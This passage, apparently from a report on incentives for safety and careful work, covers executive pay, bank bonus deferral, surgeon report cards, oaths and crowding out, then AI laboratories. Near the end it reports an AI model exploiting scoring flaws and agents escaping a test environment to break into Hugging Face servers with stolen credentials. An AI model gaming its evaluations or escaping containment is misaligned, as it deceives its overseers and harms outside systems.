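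Even an accurate injury count can be low when the risk of a major accident is high. In April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people, nine of them employees of the rig's owner, Transocean. The company still described 2010 as its "best year in safety performance" and paid executives part of their safety bonus, because its bonus formula, working as designed, used the rate and potential severity of recorded incidents across the whole fleet. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

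Some employers instead pay workers who report hazards or near misses. Colleagues then have no reason to object to a report. Workers can abuse this by filing many trivial reports, which wastes inspectors' time but is much less dangerous than leaving hazards unreported.

### How Microsoft pays for security

Computer security is also hard to measure, since a company without a known breach may be careful or may not have found the intruder. Microsoft has tried to base pay for security on judgement. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials through the company's systems, and a government review board later called the intrusion preventable. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees in 2024 to put security first. He also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for that year, and the board cut it by about half, to $5.2 million.

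Microsoft then made security a regular part of executive pay. Its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) sets out the rules for the year to June 2025. A formula based on revenue and operating income determined 70% of Nadella's annual cash incentive. An operational assessment by the independent directors determined the other 30%. They scored him from 0 to 200% in three equally weighted categories: security; products, customers and stakeholders; and culture. For the other named executives, the assessment determined 50% of the incentive.

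That reward for security looks less substantial alongside Nadella's share award. His target cash incentive was three times his salary, or $7.5 million, and his target share award was $50 million.

| Part of Nadella's pay | Target | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.50m | 4.2% |
| Cash for revenue and operating income | $5.25m | 8.8% |
| Cash for security | $0.75m | 1.25% |
| Cash for products, customers, stakeholders and culture | $1.50m | 2.5% |
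| Shares | $50.00m | 83.3% |

The share award depends on four measures of revenue growth. Growth at Azure, the cloud computing business, counts for 35%. The company then multiplies the result by a factor of 0.75 to 1.5, depending on how its total return to shareholders over three years compares with that of other large American companies.

Nadella scored 140% for security, which earned him $1.05 million. A perfect score would have earned $1.5 million. Azure's revenue grew by 34.6% against a target of 36.8%, which cut that part of the share payout to 85.5% of its target. On awards of $50 million a year, that reduces the payout by about $2.5 million before the multiplier. A chief executive who cared only about money would therefore give up a perfect security score to gain two points of Azure growth.

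The same is probably true of the other executives. Amy Hood, the finance chief, had target pay of about $23 million. Even if the directors had based her whole operational assessment on security, security would have determined about 5% of that amount.

A serious breach could also drive away customers and lower the share price, so the share award gives executives some reason to care about security, but only about failures that come to light and that customers punish. The halved bonus in 2024 shows that a board can cut pay by much more than a category's weight. But the board made that cut after a public scandal and at Nadella's own request, and an executive who neglected security without causing a scandal could not expect a similar cut.

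The directors' reasons give some idea of what they could see. They credited Nadella with assigning the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to a security programme, with progress in all six of its areas, and with helping more than 700 rural hospitals. These efforts are real, and some are large, but they are mainly activities that a company can list. They don't show whether a product manager who found a flaw at the last minute felt free to delay a launch.

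The combined operational scores of Microsoft's five named executives all fell between 140% and 157%, on a scale from 0 to 200%. These scores could reflect the high and similar ratings that managers elsewhere tend to give, or the executives may have done well in a year when Microsoft's revenue grew by 15%. Security was Nadella's lowest-scoring category, so the directors did at least distinguish it from the others.

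In October 2026 Microsoft asked shareholders to approve $90.6 million for Nadella, about 6% less than the year before. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue helped reduce his cash bonus.

### Waiting for the harm to appear

Bankers can earn a bonus this year on loans that go bad five years later. The top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman Brothers together took out roughly $2.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, the year both banks collapsed. With deferral, the bank holds back part of a bonus for some years and can cancel it during that time. Clawback means demanding back a bonus already paid. It is much harder than cancelling, because the banker may have spent the money, paid tax on it or hired a lawyer to fight the demand.

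British banks must defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff whose decisions could seriously harm the bank, unless the bonus is small. The most senior managers used to wait at least three years for the first instalment and at least seven for the last. In October 2025 the regulators cut these minimums to one year and four years. Banks must also be able to claw back bonuses for years after awarding them if there was misbehaviour or a serious failure of risk management.

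Paying deferred bonuses sooner reduces the amount a reckless banker can expect to lose. Suppose a hidden problem has a 20% chance of coming to light each year, and the bank then cancels whatever it has not yet paid. The banker would lose on average 66% of the deferred bonus if it were paid in equal instalments in years three to seven, but only 41% if the equal instalments were paid in years one to four.

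The longer wait is expensive, however, because bankers value pay less the later they receive it, and the delay applies to careful bankers as well as reckless ones. To someone who discounts future pay at 10% a year, £100,000 spread over years one to four is worth £79,000 today, and spread over years three to seven it is worth £63,000. To match £100,000 paid today, the bank would have to promise £126,000 on the shorter schedule and £160,000 on the longer one.

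American rules are narrower. Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to recover bonuses from executives when they correct serious errors in their accounts. The rule covers the previous three years and applies even if the executive did nothing wrong, but the company recovers only the excess over what the executive would have received under the correct figures. The rule does not cover reckless lending if the bank reports its loans accurately. American regulators proposed compulsory deferral of bonuses at the largest banks in 2016, and several did so again in 2024, but they adopted neither proposal.

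A company can choose to go further. Microsoft's policy also lets its directors seek repayment from an executive who committed a significant legal or compliance violation, knew about it, or was wilfully blind to it. An executive who was merely careless, and never asked whether the tests had been done properly, would probably keep the money.

Delaying pay does not by itself tie it to conduct either. Many companies hand over shares in stages, chiefly to keep staff and make them care about the share price. Microsoft's other named executives receive part of their shares this way over four years. An engineer at such a company who skips a check still receives every share on time if they stay in the job.

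### Whether deferral makes bankers more careful

The best study of actual rules is probably *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021), which examined British banks after Britain began regulating bankers' pay. The banks came to pose less risk to the financial system relative to firms the rules did not cover, as regulators intended. More chief executives also left voluntarily. Regulators were tightening many other rules after the financial crisis, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in risk came from the pay rules.

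*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015) isolates the effect of delaying pay, though on a much smaller scale. Cole, Kanz and Klapper had loan officers at Indian banks assess past applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Officers who earned money for good loans and lost it for bad ones examined the files more carefully and made more profitable decisions. The effect was weaker when the researchers paid the same reward three months later. The delay revealed nothing new about the loans, so the experiment shows that waiting weakens the incentive but doesn't test whether better information would make up for that.

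Deferral also can't prevent a mistake that the banker believes is a good decision. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that banks did no better in the crisis when their chief executives had more of their own wealth in the bank's shares. Many of those chief executives lost tens of millions of dollars, which suggests that they had not seen the danger.

Someone also has to be willing to cancel deferred pay. Wells Fargo's chief executive, John Stumpf, eventually lost about $69 million in pay, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, lost about $67 million. A newspaper had described the pressure on branch staff in 2013, but the board did not act on the two executives' pay until September 2016, when the scandal was national news. Until then, they had little reason to think their unpaid shares were at risk.

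Barclays withheld pay over dishonesty rather than lending. In 2019 its chief executive, Jes Staley, whom regulators had fined in 2018 over the anonymous letter, approved a misleading letter to the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He left in 2021, and in 2023 the bank withheld £17.8 million that he would otherwise have received, far more than the 2018 fine. Without deferral, most of the money would have been out of reach by the time the regulator made its decision.

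People can also escape the cancellation of their deferred pay by changing jobs. The new bank often replaces the deferred pay they forfeit by leaving, and the old employer then has nothing left to cancel. British regulators responded by requiring that these replacement awards be cancellable if the old employer later finds misconduct.

### When each way of paying works

A proxy works when the counted step is most of what the employer wants and someone other than the bonus recipient creates the record. Thyroid tests meet both conditions, notes about advice fail the second, and Wells Fargo's accounts failed both. The employer also needs to check samples of the work it does not reward, as Doran and colleagues recommend, because the damage to that work took three years to appear. No such proxy exists for deciding whether a doubt is serious enough to stop a launch.

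That decision needs the judgement of people who can examine the work itself and who sometimes give low scores. The bonus must also be large enough to compete with the pay set by formula. A board can check this by comparing the most an executive could gain for good security with what they would lose by narrowly missing a sales target. At Microsoft, the figures were about $1.5 million for security and $2.5 million for sales. If security had made up 10% of Nadella's target pay, $6 million would have depended on it.

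Deferred pay suits work where failures surface within a few years and there is a record of who was responsible. It works reasonably well for bad loans, but not for a bridge that cracks after 40 years. The people who can cancel the bonus must also have some reason to do so before a scandal forces them to.

Deferring pay lets a company penalize harm that is discovered later, but it doesn't reward the person who prevented harm. An engineer whose warning stopped a dangerous launch gets the same deferred bonus as a colleague who noticed nothing, or a smaller one if the delay reduced sales. In the ten-day case, the company could hold back part of any bonus for the benchmark score until customers had used the model for several months. It would still need someone to read the team's notes on the altered tests and reward a good investigation, even one that found no cause.

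## Reputation, codes of conduct and professional motives

People outside the company could also reward the team that investigated the altered tests. If other engineers hear that the team handled the problem well, they may want to work with its members, and another employer may offer those members better jobs. A reputation is what other people believe about how someone will behave. It can bring rewards for conduct that no contract mentions, and the employer does not have to pay for them.

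### What a reputation depends on

Reputation influences conduct only if someone can tell good work from bad, a record of it reaches people who were not there, and those people act on it. Restaurants meet these conditions easily, because diners can taste the food and post reviews, and later customers can read them and go elsewhere. American financial advisers have public disciplinary records, but many customers never look at them. The AI team's notes would probably impress other engineers, but they are confidential. The team's benchmark score is public, so reputation may just add to the reward for the measured task.

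Bad conduct also damages a reputation faster than good conduct builds one. Suppose one scientist in ten is careless, and a careless scientist has a 20% chance of having to withdraw a paper within ten years, compared with 1% for a careful one. When a scientist withdraws a paper, colleagues should raise their estimate of the chance that this person is careless from 10% to 69%. After ten years without a withdrawal, they should lower it only to about 8%, because most careless scientists also go ten years without one.

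### Publishing surgeons' death rates

In December 1990 New York began publishing how many patients died after heart bypass surgery at each hospital, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. The states adjusted these "report cards" for how ill patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look incompetent.

Adjustment can't fully solve this problem because a surgeon at the bedside can see risks that the state's database doesn't record. Suppose 80 of a surgeon's 100 patients have a 2% risk of dying in surgery. The other 20 look the same in the database, but the surgeon can see that their risk is 10%. If the surgeon operates on everyone, the expected death rate is 3.6%. Turning away the 20 sicker patients cuts it to 2%. But if those patients have a 20% chance of dying without the operation, the expected number of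 deaths among all 100 rises from 3.6 to 5.6.

Surgeons would have reasons to avoid sick patients even if the adjustment for patients' risk were perfect on average. Results for these patients vary more, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon, while a few lucky survivals would hardly help. If skill matters most in difficult cases, weak surgeons have a further reason to avoid them, because their results with healthy patients look almost as good as anyone's.

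Early research on the New York report cards found that deaths among bypass patients fell sharply, but it looked only at people who had the operation, and surgeons can choose whom they operate on. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided this problem by following all elderly Medicare patients who entered hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, about 1.77 million people, whether or not they had surgery. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

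After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were 4–5% less ill than the trend elsewhere would predict, judging by their hospital use in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a group had not become healthier. The share of them who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, the main alternative to bypass. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%, and they had more repeat heart attacks. The evidence on deaths was less consistent.

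The report cards did have one of the benefits their supporters expected. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better equipped to treat them. Even so, Dranove and colleagues concluded that the policy raised costs and harmed patients on balance, at least in the short run. Their data end only a few years after the report cards first appeared, so the study could have missed slower improvements in surgery.

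In a survey that the researchers cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, which supports the finding about avoidance. According to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), research suggests that only public report cards change the quality of care and the choice of patients. Publicity therefore seems to motivate surgeons both to improve and to cheat. A public ranking of AI companies' safety could likewise tempt the companies to skip tests they expect to fail.

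### Disgrace and honour

A retraction is a journal's public withdrawal of a paper for fraud or honest error. It is an unusually good fit for the conditions a reputation needs, because the notice is permanent and other scientists can judge the fault and respond by citing the author less. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, compared faculty members who had a paper retracted with others who had not. Citations to the first group's earlier, unretracted papers fell by 10% on average relative to the comparison group. Readers apparently concluded that the older work was less reliable than they had thought.

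After fraud, eminent scientists suffered a larger proportional loss than less distinguished ones, but eminence made no detectable difference after an honest mistake. This is encouraging, since a famous name seems to give little protection to someone who invents data.

Such penalties might lead scientists to hide their errors. But *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that authors who reported their own errors lost no citations to their earlier work. These authors may differ from those exposed by others, and their errors may be less serious. Still, the result suggests that a profession can punish faults without punishing those who report their own.

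Honours can work too, even when they are worth nothing outside a small community. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested this on the German-language Wikipedia, where many new volunteers soon stop contributing. Each month for 11 months, Gallus used a computer script and a manual check to find about 370 newcomers who had made useful edits, then gave 150 of them, chosen at random, an award called the Edelweiss with Star. Winners received a small picture on their discussion page and a place on an official list, but no money. The award could hardly help their careers either, because most people edit Wikipedia under a pseudonym.

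In the following month, 42% of the winners were still active, compared with 35% of the others. That is about ten extra volunteers for every 150 pictures. The difference lasted through the next four quarters, and winners also did more of the dull maintenance work that readers never see.

An award does not require an exact measure of performance, which makes it attractive for work such as safety investigations. But Gallus measured how an award affects people after they win it. The winners had not worked for the prize, so the experiment does not show whether people would take more care in the hope of winning one. Awards may also disappoint the people who don't win. Gallus did not hand out the higher levels of the award at random, partly because a volunteer who had tried for a second star and missed it might be discouraged.

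### Seals that attract the wrong websites

When outsiders can't judge someone's conduct, a certifier can judge it for them and issue a seal. In the early 2000s, many websites paid a company called TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether the sites deserved it. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm he advised, whose software signed up at websites with new email addresses and installed the sites' programs on test computers. It recorded how much junk mail and spyware (software that secretly tracks the user) arrived.

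Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this test. Among roughly half a million popular sites without it, the share was 2.5%, so a cautious visitor would have done better to avoid sites with the seal.

Privacy seals can attract dishonest sites through adverse selection, in which an offer appeals most to the people its maker least wants to attract. Health insurance at a single price, for example, appeals most to people who expect to fall ill. A site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses gains more from a privacy seal than a shop that everybody already trusts, because many of the site's visitors would otherwise leave. If the certifier barely checks applicants, the dishonest site can buy the seal as easily as the honest one.

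By Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to update a belief on new evidence, a seal should increase a visitor's trust only if:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, untrustworthy sites were more likely than trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal (0.38% versus 0.17%).

The certifier had little immediate reason to correct this, because the sites paid its fees. TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a site to change anything. Visitors may have kept trusting the seal because TRUSTe's first clients were respectable companies, whose good reputation carried over to later ones. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. This trend is approximate, because Edelman judged the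 older lists by the sites' later behaviour.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding and described its process as rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules largely did not cover, but visitors who saw the word "trust" probably didn't make that distinction. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015) later approved a settlement of its complaint that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013.

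A rival seal from BBBOnLine, an offshoot of a long-established business association, required applicants to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the data were untrustworthy, a lower rate than among uncertified sites, though the numbers are too small to be sure. The careful checks were slow, and a backlog of applicants built up. The programme issued only a few hundred seals and later closed to new applicants. A certifier of careful conduct also has to choose how strict its checks should be. Checks that would put off careless practitioners take time and money, and the people paying for the certificate may prefer an easier one.

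### Showing developers a code

A code of conduct sets out what members of a profession expect of each other and gives disciplinary panels a standard to judge them by. Its authors usually hope that it will also improve decisions that no panel reviews. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) describes its code as a basis for ethical decision making. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it serves that purpose.

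In one study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, many of them based on dilemmas that developers had described online. In one, they chose between taking work home on a personal hard drive and staying late at the office.

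The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. One decision, which resembled the Volkswagen scandal, was whether to write software that would cheat a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code and 21 of the 56 who did not were willing to write it.

With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points on a single question. Both groups also heard that their employer valued ethics, so the result concerns the text of the code rather than the effect of having an employer that values ethics. The participants risked nothing by their answers. In other occupations, several studies have found that people make fewer unethical decisions when they see a code, while others have found no effect.

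One explanation is that codes are too general. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that codes fail to guide engineers who face uncertain situations. For example, a code can require the AI team to avoid harm, but it cannot specify how many of the team's ten days to spend on the altered tests.

Another explanation is that developers often know what is right but lack the time or power to do it. Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) cites research by Widder and colleagues in which engineers who noticed an ethical problem often had no power to deal with it. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of developers, 14 of the 22 who put deadlines first said that this priority interfered with ethical considerations. These numbers are tiny, but they are more consistent with the multitask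 problem than with a shortage of codes.

A vivid example may influence decisions more than a list of principles. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. However, students were not randomly assigned to follow the news, and those who follow it may be more cautious anyway.

### An oath for every banker

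An oath turns a code into a personal promise. After the financial crisis, the Dutch parliament wanted bankers to take one, as others have since proposed for AI engineers. *Swearing to be a Good Banker* (Loonen and Rutgers, 2016) describes how the government introduced the oath against the advice of the Council of State, its independent adviser on legislation. Board members had to take it from January 2013, and all other bank staff from January 2015. They promise, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the centre, to obey the law and to keep secrets. The finance minister admitted that nobody knew whether the oath would work.

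In a survey that Loonen and Rutgers ran in March 2014, before the bankers' oath covered all staff, bank employees were particularly opposed to it. According to Dutch News' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016), researchers later found that two thirds of financial staff who swore the oath did not feel bound by it.

A bankers' oath, like a privacy seal, can be tested by whether it helps customers tell who is honest. The oath fails this test because honest and dishonest bankers all have to swear it. Any benefit must come from changing how bankers behave.

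An oath could do this even without enforcement. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023), in *Why do oaths work?*, distinguish three consequences of breaking an oath: the other party thinks less of the oath-breaker, onlookers think less of them, and they think less of themselves. Customers and onlookers can think less of a banker only if they discover the breach, which they seldom do when they can't judge the advice. The oath then relies mainly on the banker's self-respect, which is part of m, the person's own motive. Loonen and Rutgers cite research in which voluntary promises influenced behaviour more than forced ones, which suggests that an oath required by law may have less effect than a voluntary one.

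Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested the oath by sending 51 trained actors, posing as customers, to 201 Dutch bank branches. Each actor claimed to have €12,000 in savings and asked whether to borrow to buy an €8,000 car. An independent budgeting institute recommended an emergency reserve of €3,800 for someone in this position, which left €8,200. The customer could therefore buy the car without a loan, but the bank would earn money from one.

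When the customer did not mention the oath, 46.3% of advisers favoured the loan. The share fell to 29.9% when the customer first remarked that bank employees take an oath and asked what it was for. Asking how the bank protected its customers' interests, without mentioning the oath, did not significantly change the share. So the oath seems to have reminded advisers of more than the general idea of putting customers first.

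Every adviser had already sworn the oath, so the experiment measured the effect of a reminder, not of the oath itself. If the visits were divided equally, 31 advisers in one group and 20 in the other recommended the loan, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Advisers may also have guessed that a customer who knew about the oath would know where to complain. Nearly half of the advisers who received no reminder recommended the loan, despite having promised to put customers first.

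The Dutch oath is enforced by a disciplinary body that can reprimand bank employees, fine them up to €25,000 or ban them from banking for up to three years. Its published cases include staff who looked up acquaintances' accounts without a business reason and staff who forged signatures. Such acts leave far more evidence than a slightly selfish recommendation about a car loan. The disciplinary body's effect on conduct is hard to separate from the oath's because both began to apply to all bank staff on the same day.

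The Dutch debated whether their bankers' oath should carry sanctions. Supporters in parliament thought that an oath without them would seem too voluntary. A critic cited by Loonen and Rutgers replied that the oath should appeal to bankers' pride in their work and carry no penalties.

### When a penalty weakens conscience

That critic's worry resembles crowding out, in which outside rewards or penalties weaken people's own motives. In the small model, effort on unmeasured work depends on m + r. If introducing the incentive r lowers the motive m by d, the sum becomes m − d + r, so the incentive reduces that effort when d is greater than r.

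Take the earlier example, with γ = 0.5, β = 0.8 and m = 1, and suppose that any outside reward lowers m by 0.4.

| | m | r | Unmeasured effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside reward | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Small reward | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| Large reward | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
| Reward withdrawn, motive does not recover | 0.6 | 0 | 0.27 |

A small reward does harm, while a large one more than makes up for the lost motive. The outcome is worst when the employer introduces a reward and then withdraws it.

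The best-known evidence comes from Israeli day-care centres. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late, forcing a teacher to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then under $3, for being at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Late arrivals at the centres with the fine roughly doubled over the next few weeks. Those centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but parents went on arriving late.

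The usual interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy cheaply. In the notation above, this would mean their guilt had been worth more than 10 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that does not involve guilt. Parents may have feared that repeated lateness would lead to something serious, such as losing the child's place, and concluded from the small fine that it would not. The study is also small, with only ten centres.

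The same researchers found that the size of a payment matters. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those paid nothing per correct answer got about 28 right on average, those paid a tenth of a shekel for each got about 23, and those paid a whole shekel got about 35. The table shows a similar pattern.

### Rewards felt as control or as recognition

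Psychologists have run many experiments on whether rewards reduce interest in a task. Typically, people work on an enjoyable puzzle, and a random half receive a reward. The experimenter then leaves everyone alone and records how long they carry on with the puzzle for its own sake.

Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 such experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis. Expected tangible rewards, such as money or prizes, reduced the time people later chose to spend on the task by about a third of a standard deviation. Praise increased that time by about as much. Unexpected rewards had no clear effect.

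They attribute this to the two ways people can interpret a reward. People can take it as a sign that someone else is controlling what they do, which weakens their interest, or that they are good at the task, which strengthens it. Praise can also feel controlling if people are told that they did as they should. A hospital that pays a nurse $5 for each completed safety form gives the impression of control, while a senior colleague who reads one of the nurse's reports and explains what it prevented shows the nurse that the work was good. Similarly, Gallus says awards may weaken motivation if recipients feel that the givers are trying to control them.

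Judy Cameron and David Pierce, who disagreed with Deci and his colleagues for years, found no general harm from rewards in their own meta-analyses. Harm appeared mainly when people already liked the task and received a tangible reward that depended little on how well they did it. Rewards for dull tasks increased interest. Much professional work combines interesting and dull tasks. An engineer, for example, may enjoy tracking down a strange test result and dislike writing it up.

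The puzzle experiments also measure interest after the reward has stopped. They show whether m fell, but an employer who keeps paying cares about m + r. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 40 years of research on performance, Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford found that people's own motivation predicted their performance whether or not they also had an incentive. Motivation predicted quality better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted quantity.

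### Evidence against a general effect

If crowding out were common and strong, rewards would often fail in ordinary life. Blood donation is a good test because the social scientist Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that payment would drive away people who gave out of kindness. In 2013, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of 19 rewards for donors, including gift cards and time off work, and found that 18 of them increased donations.

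The bonus in the Chinese factories also raised output. British doctors' recorded care fell after payments ended, but this is only weak evidence of crowding out because there are doubts about the record-keeping.

In an experiment comparing money with recognition, Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and Kelsey Jack (2014) recruited hairdressers and barbers in Lusaka, Zambia, to sell condoms for a public health programme. Some received a commission, some received stars on a chart that hung in the salon, and others worked as volunteers. Those who received stars sold about twice as many condoms as the others. Those on commission sold about as many as the volunteers, so paying them had not reduced their wish to help.

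Rewards can also change who applies for a job. In a later Zambian study, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) advertised health worker posts in some districts as a way to serve the community and in others as the start of a career. The health workers recruited through the career advertisements made 29% more home visits, although one might expect such advertisements to attract people who cared less about patients. Both groups had the same pay and prospects once in the job.

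The evidence therefore supports a narrower concern than the day-care story raises. Crowding out is most likely when the payment is small, the person already feels a duty to do the work, and the payment looks like a price for neglecting it. A token fine for an engineer who skips a safety review would meet all three conditions. An employer who is unsure could introduce a reward in half its teams, withdraw it after a few months, and check whether those teams then do less than they did before the reward.

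## What AI laboratories and conferences reward, and what they could reward

No AI laboratory is known to have run a trial like that. The laboratories publish very little about how they pay and promote researchers, so outsiders must infer their incentives from launches, interviews and public disputes.

### What a higher score earns

A high benchmark score draws attention to a company, even from its safety critics. The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) partly by their rank on Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

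*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes a field that measures progress on shared benchmarks and rewards novelty and quick publication. Researchers get little credit for reporting negative results or repeating others' experiments to check them.

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Two months later OpenAI promised about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses, reportedly worth millions of dollars for some of them. Neither company appears to have published how it set these amounts. A researcher with a record of raising scores is presumably worth more to a company that has fallen behind, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

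Outsiders also cannot see whether safety work helps anyone get promoted. According to the jobs website Built In, OpenAI's public materials do not detail how often or on what grounds it promotes people. No leading laboratory appears to publish the safety criteria in its performance reviews, or to confirm that it has any.

Executive pay at listed companies is easier to study. Haggerty, in *AI in Incentive Plans*, describes a review of about 2,500 statements to shareholders from 2026. Only 58 companies had tied executive incentives to AI, and most of those rewarded adopting it or building the skills to use it. One industrial company replaced the environmental and social part of its annual bonus with AI adoption, weighted at about 5%. Microsoft's small bonus for security looks unusual beside these plans.

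The closest thing to a public rule on laboratories' incentives is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which most of the leading Western laboratories have signed. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that signatories must keep their risk staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. Rewarding correct estimates is sensible, since staff would raise false alarms if they were paid to find risks and keep quiet if they were paid to find none. The companies have not disclosed how they meet this requirement.

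### How scores rise without better models

In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on Arena. The version that anyone could download later ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the launch. Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper's analysis.

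Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants, and the chance variation in each one's score has a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of the 27 will score about 20 points above its true level, and about 20 points above a rival's single entry of the same quality.

Models can also inflate their own scores, as in the ten-day case. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited scoring flaws in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks.

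All of this can happen without any researcher being dishonest. A team that tests 27 variants may just want to release the best one. But if a team gained 20 points by luck, neither the team nor its managers have a reason to find that out.

### Concerns that nobody raises

Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, analysed interviews with AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. The engineers had ethical concerns but little power to act on them, whatever their experience or employer, and one said of such concerns, "I think none of them get raised."

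The study identifies five mechanisms that keep a concern from changing anything:

- **Fragmented responsibility.** Many engineers work far from the people who use the product, and feel less responsible for what happens to them.
- **Displacement by compliance.** A tool or a checklist takes the place of thinking about the problem.
- **Misaligned incentives.** Leaders reward speed over rigour.
- **Financial displacement.** Commercial pressure wears down people's ethical motivation over time, which would lower m in the small model.
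- **Mismatched skills.** Companies ask engineers to make ethical judgements for which nobody trained them.

Interviews are good evidence of how engineers explain their silence but weaker evidence of its causes, because most people would rather blame their company's structure than their own lack of courage. Still, Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude that more ethics training won't fix the problem, which is consistent with the experiment in which reading the ACM's code changed none of the developers' decisions.

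A concern can also fade when people break a safety norm and no disaster follows, so the breach gradually becomes the new norm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. In January 1986 they argued against launching in freezing weather, but managers overruled them and seven astronauts died.

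Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI laboratories are vulnerable to the same drift. They cite pressure to release, confidence based on past luck, divisions between teams that keep bad news from spreading, and overseers who lose their independence. Under such pressure the burden of proof shifts, as it did at NASA, where engineers once had to show that a flight was safe but by 1986 had to show that it was unsafe.

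A run of releases without serious harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a habit such as ignoring altered tests carries a 5% chance of serious harm at each release, a company still has about a 60% chance of getting through ten releases without any. If it does, an engineer who objected each time will seem to have been wrong ten times.

Barkett and colleagues concede that they cannot prove the drift is happening. Laboratories have repeatedly revised their safety policies, which might be drift or learning. They suggest that a revision looks like learning if it follows new safety findings and like normalisation if it follows a competitor's launch. They also admit that people who work on AI safety are far more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

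### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Some people do raise concerns, which leaves the question of what happens to them afterward. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident.

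Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and that Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

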